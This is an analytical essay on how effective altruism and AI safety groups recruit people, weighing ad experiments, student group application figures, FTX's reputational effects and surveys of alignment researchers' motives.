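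A recruitment message may stop working once many advertisers use it. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) studied advertisements on a Spanish-language platform for technology jobs. Gender-neutral wording attracted more women, but only when few of the other advertisements they saw also used it. Similarly, an AI safety pitch that does well in one programme's trial could stop working if every other programme copies it. A moral pitch could also become less effective if companies building more powerful AI advertise that their work will benefit humanity, because students who read both advertisements would see less difference between them.

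### From village health posts to AI safety

The local job market explains much of the Zambian result. Just over half of the people with the necessary qualifications were out of work or doing unpaid work, and most applicants were farmers. The promised career was also in health. By 2019 only 5 of the original 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training, and all five wanted to stay in health work as nurses or midwives.

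An ambitious AI safety researcher may find that her best next job is at a company making AI more powerful. A career pitch could then attract the same able people, who would leave a few years later, and if enough of them left, the losses could outweigh the gain in numbers. The Zambian trial does little to rule this out, because the researchers measured retention over 18 months and the ministry made recruits wait two years before they could apply for higher posts.

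High pay also changes what an employer can infer about applicants. In the model, the most talented applicants must care about the work, because they give up better options to do it. If a machine learning engineer could earn several times as much elsewhere, her application to a small charity is fairly good evidence that she cares. But if an AI company pays its safety staff as much as everyone else, an engineer who doesn't care at all might still apply. Matching industry pay may be the only way to hire some excellent people, but the employer then has to judge their motives another way.

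An AI safety employer can judge technical skill from past work or a test task, but it can't easily tell whether applicants worry about extinction, because anyone can say they do. The Zambian panels could look at exam results, and three of the five panel members came from the local neighbourhood health committee, yet the traits the researchers measured explained only 44% of the gap in household visits between the two groups. The career poster had attracted people who were better at the job in ways that exam scores and questionnaires missed, so a panel using the community poster couldn't have made up the difference by screening more carefully. The kind of people who apply therefore matters even to an employer with a good interview process.

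Motive matters more when the work is hard to check. The Zambian health workers sent a text message after every household visit, and the researchers could compare those messages with clinic records and a survey of families. AI safety research is much harder to check, and a researcher has more freedom to choose a problem because it is fashionable or easy to publish. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, people who care about the result put in more effort, and Deserranno found that the most socially motivated promoters did better work. Both are reasons to give motive more weight when hiring independent researchers.

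An AI safety programme could run a similar trial itself, but it would need a long mailing list. Suppose 1% of students apply to an introductory course after one advertisement and 1.5% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the programme would have to send each advertisement to about 7,700 students, and it would get about 77 applicants from one and 116 from the other. If one in ten of them eventually worked in the field, the programme would be comparing about 8 people with 12, which is too few to be confident which advertisement was better at recruiting them.

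## Recruiting under the EA name and under the AI safety name

In 2022 and 2023, several universities had both an EA group and an AI safety group, often started by the same people. Because both recruited on the same campuses, their results are the closest available thing to a direct comparison of the names, though students were not randomly assigned to the groups.

### Five times as many applications

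In June 2023 an organiser who had run Stanford's EA student group and later helped with the AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard argued that the AI safety name worked better for recruiting. Over the previous year, AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar outreach, and the ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students with significant research experience or top results in international maths and science competitions took part in the safety programmes, but very few such students took part in the EA ones.

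He thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios, but gave no figures for them. Graduate students and professors also took more interest in the safety groups.

The safety groups played down the ethics. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a report from late 2022, the organisers say they advertised interesting technical problems that also happened to be extremely important, rather than a way to do good. Their introductory course that autumn drew over 230 applicants. They enrolled about 130, and about 60 were still attending when the report appeared. The drop-out rate was higher at MIT, where the groups had no office and started later in the term.

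The organiser acknowledged that the safety groups were too new for anyone to know how many applications would lead to careers, and that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting changes than he supposed. He also worried that recruits with little altruism might realise their efforts would barely change their own chance of survival, and do something else. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and wouldn't initially have joined an AI safety group. He still wanted to move some resources towards safety groups while keeping the EA ones going.

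The safety course's fivefold lead in applicants is too large for drop-out during the course to erase. If both programmes enrolled the same share of their applicants, and the safety course kept 46% of its participants (60 out of 130) while the EA course kept everyone, the safety course would still finish with 2.3 times as many people. The EA course would then produce more AI safety workers only if its participants were more than 2.3 times as likely to go into the field. That is a lot to expect, since many of them will choose to work on poverty or animals instead, but Zabel's impression that a surprisingly large share of people in the field came through EA is a reason not to rule it out.

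### What else differed

A student who sees "AI Alignment" on a poster knows the event will be about AI, which interests many people at MIT. A club for using AI to forecast the weather might also have drawn far more programmers than the EA group, for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy. The safety groups also sought out such students by advertising on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and maths classes and asking members to message their friends.

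Some of the people who answered cared about AI but not about safety. One organiser warned a newer group at another university that any advert for an AI course will attract people like this, and said that many students in the Harvard and MIT research programme seemed to be among them. The organiser advised starting with several weeks on safety, so that these people could leave before learning technical skills. In their report, the groups drew nearly the opposite lesson from losing half the class. Participants liked the technical material best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left, so the groups were looking for ways to teach it sooner.

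Earlier longtermist outreach also helped with recruitment. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* explains that the group began after a full semester in which organisers gave out copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners about existential risk. It credits this outreach with a big part of the group's success. Organisers then wrote individually to people they already knew to be interested, and nearly all of them joined. A reader asked how things would have gone without the earlier outreach. The question matters because some of the group's early members may have come for the longtermist argument, which the new name left out.

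The safety groups also kept teaching ethics. The MIT comparison argues that the distinction between existential and lesser risks leads naturally to population ethics and to altruism towards future generations. It also reports a low-confidence impression that the most involved students asked how they could reduce existential risk the most, not which problem was the most fun. So the fivefold ratio compares two names and two first impressions, and can't show what happens when a programme drops ethics altogether.

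The two groups may also have taken applicants from each other. Suppose 200 students apply to the safety group and 40 to the EA group, but 60 of the 200 would have applied to the EA group if it had been the only one on campus. The EA name could then have attracted 100 people by itself, and its real disadvantage would be two to one. A reader from Carnegie Mellon reported little overlap between the people at AI safety events and those at EA events. That could mean each name attracts people the other can't, which would be a reason to keep both, or only that students with limited free time pick one club.

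Two events in November 2022 complicate the comparison further. FTX collapsed, which damaged EA's name, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI widely discussed. The Harvard group's core grew from about 15 students in the summer of 2022 to 35 by March 2023, when The Harvard Crimson wrote about the group amid heightened public concern over AI. But neither event can explain most of the 230 applications in the autumn, because some participants had reached the eighth week of the course by the end of November and must have applied well before FTX collapsed. The fivefold ratio covers the whole year, and the two events may have widened it in the spring.

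### Students who end up in capabilities work

A reader asked the organiser how much capabilities research the safety groups were likely to produce. He guessed about one part for every 20 parts of safety research, with a range from one per 10 to one per 50, but said he didn't really trust his numbers. Others thought this too optimistic. One knew people who had come through AI safety groups, couldn't or wouldn't find a safety job, and went to work on capabilities instead. Another had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to do the same.

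Even the pessimists' version is far from the invented example in which 35 recruits left for every 15 who stayed. Some of these people left because there were too few safety jobs, which would push out altruists too. The organiser thought that AI safety groups rarely get people interested in AI who weren't already, and that, if anything, EA groups do this more often. If so, most of a safety group's members who go on to build AI systems would have built them anyway, and the group may have diverted those who stay in safety from capabilities work.

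### A fair trial

To isolate the effect of the name, a university would have to advertise the same course, with the same teachers, syllabus, budget and free dinners, under the EA name to some students and under the AI safety name to others. It would have to assign the adverts at random within one mailing list and send them in the same week. The adverts could also vary the moral premise.

| Who the advert says is running the course | "AI might kill everyone alive" | "AI might kill everyone alive and prevent countless future lives" |
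| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI safety group | Advert A | Advert B |
| The EA group | Advert C | Advert D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of the name, and comparing A with B the effect of the premise. If D did much worse than expected from either change alone, the name and the premise would be making each other less attractive.

The trial could be small if the name matters as much as the MIT figures suggest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between application rates of 1% and 5%, the organisers would need only about 300 students per advert, compared with 7,700 for a difference between 1% and 1.5%. Friends would compare adverts, and these groups recruit largely through friends, so it might be better to randomise by dormitory, though that would take more students. Students should also learn who runs the course before committing to it. Finding all the applicants again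 five years later and asking what they do would be the expensive part.

### EA's reputation after FTX

News about a movement can put people off its name even if they don't object to its ethics. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* compiles several surveys from the months after the collapse. In a survey of university students run between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 (5.6%) of the 233 who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they explained what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked student organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, both to say that they had seen no effect. The MIT comparison also found that most top students treated the crash as a story about how crazy cryptocurrency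 was.

The student survey probably missed some of the damage. As one reader pointed out, someone can think worse of effective altruism because of FTX and still not mention it when asked to define the movement. Asking students whether they had any concerns about the movement would have been better.

Most Americans still hadn't heard of effective altruism, but those who knew of both the movement and FTX rated the movement about one and a half standard deviations lower than those who knew of only the movement. The gap is very large, but the estimate is highly uncertain, and people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways.

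AI researchers and people in the technology industry are much more likely than the average American to know about both. When a reader asked whether anyone planned to survey these groups, the reply was that nobody seemed to. People who work in policy may also have reacted more strongly than students did, though the evidence is hearsay. A member of one EA organisation reported that friendly organisations had said outright that they didn't want to be publicly associated with it because of the connection.

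The FTX crisis did its clearest damage inside the movement. In December 2022 members' average satisfaction was about 7.5 out of 10, half a point to a point lower than before the crisis. Of the 951 who rated their satisfaction both before and after, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Members run student groups and invite their friends, so the scandal could have reduced recruitment under the EA name even among students who had never heard of FTX.

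### Political attacks

By 2025 effective altruism had opponents in the US government. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, placed Anthropic in a network of "AI doomers" whom he called "committed leftists". In September 2026, in the week the Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism, its under secretary Emil Michael said that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

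The memo that circulated in the White House that month came from a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes its claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "future hypothetical people over the living". A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

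The memo's second claim is a criticism of the premise that Nanda wanted to leave out, so it wouldn't apply to a recruiter who talks only about people alive today. But most of the hostility is to the warning itself. Trump said that AI "will not be taking over" and called the whole idea a hoax. Singer also thinks that the movement's concern with extinction is what angered the administration. Renaming a group "AI Safety" would spare it the jokes about shrimp, but it would still be accused of doomerism because it gives the same warning.

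Leading figures at Anthropic had already distanced themselves from the movement. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for the company's AI, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also insisted that he isn't a member. This suggests they see little to gain from the label. Their statements are weak evidence that the label keeps recruits away, because they may simply be true, and a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to avoid a political fight. The distancing didn't stop the memo from naming both Amodeis as builders of the EA network.

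Attacks on a movement can also draw interest to it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now", and Khaleej Times reports that he cited attendance at the movement's New York conference in October 2026 as a sign of growth. However, Robinson's job gives him a reason to be optimistic, and attendance by people who are curious or already belong to the movement is not evidence about those who stayed away.

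### What organisations did next

In its 2025 announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours said it was turning to AI because AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, the risks were significant and people had done fairly little to reduce them. It did not give EA's reputation as its reason. The charity planned to put its new effort into helping people work on the problem and to keep its older material online.

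A staff member who discussed the decision with readers thought a narrower focus might lose the charity's traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI, but a broad one might never reach people with no interest in its other causes. Binksmith, another staff member, hoped the change would make the website clearer about what the charity considers most pressing. That would partly address Zabel's worry about introducing people to EA in general while hoping they would end up somewhere more specific. The change needn't reduce the website's ethical content, since Koehler, who runs the site, wanted to keep teaching EA ideas.

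At universities, AI safety groups still recruit under names separate from EA. MIT AI Alignment expects applicants to have completed a course in AI safety or have equivalent experience, and its application takes about an hour. The Harvard group now calls itself the AI Safety Student Team, or AISST. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* calls reducing catastrophic risks from AI one of the most important problems of our time, a claim that someone who cares only about those alive today can accept.

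These groups are now well funded. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups* records a grant of $1.17 million towards the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. CBAI, the initiative that received it, has advertised a ten-week research fellowship with an $8,000 stipend, free housing, weekday lunches and dinners, and mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Students may apply for any of these reasons, so growth since 2023 is weak evidence of the name's effect. There also seem to be no published figures on applicants before and after any organisation changed its name or focus.

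People can be unaware that EA events cover AI safety even when the EA name doesn't put them off. A participant in the forum debate *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met someone at the movement's 2023 London conference who hadn't known it would cover AI safety and came only because somebody recommended it after an AI safety course. A clearer name would have solved that problem without any change to the movement's ethics.

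### Two EA clubs

EA groups have also lost some of their organisers to AI safety. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes how Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania hoping to join its EA club and found its online chat empty. By 2024 the previous organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan revived the club. His introductory talk was about preventing blindness cheaply in Africa, the kind of argument that drew people into the movement 15 years earlier. The older route into AI safety through EA still works for some students, including Hassan, who had planned to be an entrepreneur and give money away but is now considering a career in AI safety. He was especially moved by a forecast in which even sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 7.6%.

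Crystal Lin, who was co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, found EA's ideas interesting but quit because she disliked "how instrumental" she felt. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave her club money and put her in touch with mentors, who she thought tended to proselytise. The club's stated aim was to introduce students to ideas, but she thought it was hard to do that without also telling them they ought to base their careers on them. An AI safety group that treats its members mainly as future researchers could make someone feel the same way.

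Another student, whom the magazine calls Alice, was of secondary-school age when she attended the Atlas Fellowship, a residential programme in Berkeley that aimed partly to introduce teenagers to EA ideas. Three men there challenged her feminist beliefs, and one kept her in an argument about biological differences until she was crying. Afterwards she limited her contact with the EA community. The EA name wasn't the reason, since the programme didn't use it.

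Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who has worked on EA's ideas for years, thinks that AI is narrowing the movement's appeal. He fears that EA will be left with a small circle of people who want to stop AI from killing everyone. If he is right, separate names would help both EA and AI safety.

### The argument for a broader base

In 2026 some people in AI safety argued that the field needed far more outsiders, whatever it called itself. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* begins with a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It argues that the public can hardly tell AI safety from effective altruism any more, and that the field should join forces with people worried about jobs, children and data centres. In a survey two years earlier about the community's big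 mistakes, 17 prominent safety experts complained mainly that it was too insular and that its arguments were too theoretical.

This argument is more about political power than recruitment, since a coalition could get a law passed without adding any researchers to the field.

The two goals do meet in people like John Sherman, who worked in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill every human being. Sherman now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to ordinary people. A warning about people alive today won over someone whom a reading group on longtermism would probably never have reached.

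His career also shows why some people in the field are nervous about recruiting people by alarming them. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people who knew the risk would reasonably want to shut AI down.

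The commentator Anton Leicht objects to the idea of a popular movement. He expects a coalition that tries to satisfy everyone to eventually drop existential risk, because popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, aren't necessarily good policy. He also worries that a badly run campaign would squander the field's credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Leicht's fear resembles Reardon's that organisations which soften their message will fill up with people who like the softer one. It applies less to a research group, which can give recruits who came for other reasons a precise problem to work on.

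### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development. The letter might suggest, but doesn't establish, that AI workers no longer need EA's moral philosophy to take the danger seriously.

The signatures can't support that conclusion. A letter attracts many signatures partly because people can sign it for different reasons. One engineer may fear for her children, while another cares about the next million years. Others may have signed because their whole team did, or because a slower AI race would benefit their employer.

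The signatures also don't show how people came to hold their views. If 800 of the signers had entered AI through effective altruism, the letter would mainly be evidence of how many people the movement had placed inside the companies. If only 100 had, the letter would show that many people had come to share the movement's concern independently. To find out, someone would have to ask the signers what first made them worry and which moral claims they accept, and put the same questions to colleagues who didn't sign.

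Signing is also much easier than changing jobs. Signing a public letter about your own industry takes some courage, but an engineer can do it and keep working on making AI more powerful. The list might still be useful to AI safety recruiters, who could call the signatories and ask what it would take for them to switch to safety work.

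## Surveys of people already working on AI safety

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people who did longtermist work, or were interested in it, how they had come to it. Some worked on AI safety, others on biosecurity or building the EA movement, and the published results rarely separate these groups.

When asked to write freely about what in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, 42% of respondents mentioned a local EA group. That figure counts a group that changed someone's career the same as one that was mildly useful. Respondents also picked the factors that had mattered most, usually four each. Open Philanthropy estimates that 45 to 50% of the 867 factors listed had to do with effective altruism or related ideas, including rationalism. The rest included a respondent's own altruism and "my mom".

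Eli Rose (2021) calculates in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that university groups received 64% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups, and that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%. But some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group gives a student responsibility and a reason to keep reading, so it could change her career even if the group's arguments had little effect on her.

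The answers also depended on whether Open Philanthropy gave respondents a list of possible influences. Local groups ranked first, or tied for first, when respondents named influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list of 34. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for funding other items on the list.

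These figures don't show what share of AI safety workers came through EA. Open Philanthropy invited only 242 people, mostly people it or its advisers knew, and it looked for those who were familiar with EA ideas or had a strong relationship with someone in the community. A researcher with no connection to the movement was unlikely to be invited. Zabel, who managed the project, later remarked that she knew few people who had been drawn into the work by existential risk alone, but this survey would have tended to miss such people.

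Rose says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data are mainly about "success stories" and would miss anyone the movement wholly repelled. People it partly repelled could still be in the sample, and respondents did report bad feelings and bad effects more often for rationalist organisations and writing than for the other influences. This suggests that rationalism puts some people off, but it doesn't show whether they object to its ideas or its manners. Nor is it evidence against EA's ethics in particular.

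Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how to attract people very similar to themselves. The 126 who answered gave such varied advice that Open Philanthropy found no single measure most of them wanted.

### Routes and causes in the EA Survey

The EA Survey is open to anyone in the movement and had about ten times as many respondents that year. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 50.7% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Among people who joined in 2020, 17.1% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from a podcast. In the 2024 survey, about 55% had first heard of it through outreach, such as an advertisement or a book by an effective altruist.

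These are routes into effective altruism, and many people who take them never work on AI. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* reports the top causes of the most engaged respondents to the EA Survey. About 48% chose a longtermist cause, 28% chose work on the movement itself or on comparing causes, and 24% chose a cause with nearer benefits, such as global poverty. So even if a student group turned every member into a committed effective altruist, it might send only a minority of them into AI safety.

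Highly engaged members favour longtermist causes more than other members do. Perhaps people come to accept longtermism as they spend time in the movement, or perhaps those who prefer to work on poverty or animals lose interest because so much of the conversation is about AI. People who leave for that reason probably stop filling in the survey, so the remaining members would look more longtermist even if nobody had changed their mind.

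### How alignment researchers differ from effective altruists

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other problems. It recruited them by posting on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The table shows some of the differences reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

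| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politically progressive | about 55% | about 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Men for each woman | about 9 | about 2 |
| Involved for at least two years | about 40% | about 65% |
| Moral values | higher on liberty | higher on compassion |
| Personality | less agreeable and conscientious | more agreeable and conscientious |

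The compassion scale covers empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people, and the liberty scale covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition and authority. AE Studio suggests that effective altruists may be more receptive to work with plainly humanitarian results than alignment researchers are.

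None of this measures impartial altruism. Someone who would do anything for their neighbours but nothing for people abroad could score high on compassion. Both groups were also unusually willing to wait for larger sums of money, which AE Studio thinks makes sense for longtermists. But that questionnaire is about the respondent's own money over weeks or months, and a careful saver may have no interest in people who will live a thousand years from now.

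The two samples are also hard to compare. Alignment researchers could be effective altruists too, whereas the EA survey was meant for people not doing technical alignment work. The differences between the groups may therefore come from the job as much as from the movement, since engineers in other fields are also mostly men. A better test of whether EA recruits a different kind of researcher would compare alignment researchers who came through EA with those who didn't.

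Both groups were more extraverted than the general population. This surprised one reader, a self-described introvert, who thought it would have been impossible to get into AI safety without constantly socialising and contacting people. If that experience is common, the field may be losing shy people, whatever ethical arguments it uses to recruit.

The effective altruists in the sample also overestimated how promising their community considers work on AI and existential risk. They expected an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84, lower than for global health or animal welfare. A newcomer who likes effective altruism but has doubts about AI may therefore underestimate how many others in the community share them.

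The low ranking for AI itself is doubtful because the EA Survey conflicts with it. More than 500 of that survey's respondents worked for EA organisations, and they gave AI risk and biosecurity higher priority than any other cause. The results may differ partly because the EA Survey asked how much priority each cause should get, while AE Studio asked how promising each one was. Someone who thinks AI safety should get most of the money could still call bed nets very promising.

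### Who answers these surveys

One reader abandoned AE Studio's survey because it was long and required answers to questions that seemed pointless. This reader guessed that busy, established researchers would do the same and that many would hesitate to share candid views with a little-known company, so the respondents would mostly be junior people with time to spare.

AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes and that its respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. About 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. This is good evidence that most respondents were real alignment researchers, but they may still not have been typical of the field.

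Another respondent, who wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher, had seen the survey in the online chat of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that was short of money, and filled it in largely to earn the camp the $40. Of the 93 donations that AE Studio lists from the alignment survey, 37 went to the camp, although only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it. The mix of respondents affects some results. The respondent from the camp's chat found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

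A survey advertised on the EA Forum and LessWrong will miss researchers who don't read those forums, and they are the most likely to have entered the field by a route other than EA. This is a more serious problem for anyone studying EA's pitch.

Other surveys also draw on narrow groups. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on that survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Respondents in industry mostly wanted jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists and project ideas. The commenter also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard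 of. Telling people about that help would be an easy way to get more of them into the field, and it wouldn't require a new argument.

A more recent poll by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, shows how much the choice of respondents matters. CaML asked whether, at the margin, work to prevent vast suffering caused by AI is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 (no) to 5 (yes), a panel of 14 researchers averaged 1.2, while voters on the EA Forum averaged −1.2. By one reader's count, about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or on whether AI systems can feel. Someone who saw only the panel's answers might conclude that preventing suffering is the field's main concern.

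### The people missing from every sample

Even if everyone in AI safety answered a survey honestly, it would miss the people whom a pitch deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have recently entered the field, 60 through EA and 40 by another route. The survey wouldn't show whether EA was the better recruiter, because it doesn't measure how many people heard each pitch. The two rows below would give identical survey results.

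| People who heard EA's pitch | Share who entered | People who heard the other pitch | Share who entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6% | 100 | 40% |
| 100 | 60% | 1,000 | 4% |

If the first row is right, the other pitch succeeded nearly seven times as often as EA's, but that wouldn't show that EA's pitch put anyone off. EA recruiters may have spoken to 1,000 students from all subjects, and the other recruiter to 100 doctoral students in machine learning who were already worried about AI. Most of the 940 people who heard EA's pitch and didn't enter the field might have turned down any invitation.

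Recruiters deciding whether to switch pitches would also need to know how many people each one would recruit that the other would not. They can't learn this from a survey of the 100 entrants.

A survey could still find a few people whom effective altruism (EA) had put off for a while. It could ask the 40 who came by another route whether they had encountered EA first and disliked it. If 12 said yes, EA's pitch had failed with at least 12 people who were willing to do the work. The survey could also ask them whether they had objected to the name, the ethics or the people involved. But these 12 entered AI safety anyway, and we can't infer from their number how many others were put off and stayed away.

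### What workers can say about their motives

Vanessa, the researcher who replied to Zabel, is evidence that people don't need to be impartial altruists to work on AI safety. A good survey could show how many others in the field aren't motivated by impartial altruism.

A survey of people already working on AI safety would have to separate what they believe from what motivates them. Suppose that 70 of 100 safety researchers agree that everyone's wellbeing matters equally. Some of the 70 may have joined because the problems were interesting, and might have joined even if they had never heard of the principle. A better question would be whether they would leave if they learned that their work helped only people now alive, or only people in their own country. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would address whether the principle motivates them.

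Respondents may also misremember what drew them in. Open Philanthropy's respondents said, on average, that they would have liked to hear about EA ideas at 16, four or five years earlier than they did. Open Philanthropy warned that some might want to look like ideal effective altruists who had always been sympathetic, or might wrongly remember having held their current beliefs when they were younger. A researcher who joined for the mathematics and later became a longtermist could sincerely report that she joined out of concern for humanity's future.

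Comparing early entrants with recent ones is also misleading if some have left. Suppose that in 2016 the field took in 50 impartial altruists and 50 people who simply liked the technical problems, and that by 2026 it still had 40 of the altruists but only 20 of the others. If the 2026 intake was again half and half, a survey that year would find altruism in 67% of the older group and 50% of the newer one. Recruits would seem to have become less altruistic, but the difference would exist only because the others had been more likely to leave.

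The mix of people entering the field can also change quickly. A commenter writing on behalf of MATS, the research training programme, told AE Studio that its applicant pool fell from 4.6 men per woman for winter 2023–24 to 2.6 for summer 2024. Open Philanthropy's respondents had typically first heard of EA ideas around 2015, so their histories may be a poor guide to what draws students who grew up with ChatGPT into the field.

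A few efforts have come closer to asking about motives directly. The organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of research weekends, offered to privately share a survey of 70 people, which one organiser described as "basically, 'what converted you'". According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, about 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and the first stage of the application asked about their motivation, background and experience.

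MATS could code those statements now and check in five years which applicants, including those it rejected, were still working on safety. This would avoid relying on people's memories and would include those who leave the field, but it would still miss people who never applied. Applicants also have reason to write what they think the selectors want to read, so MATS would learn more by asking them again after it had made its decisions.
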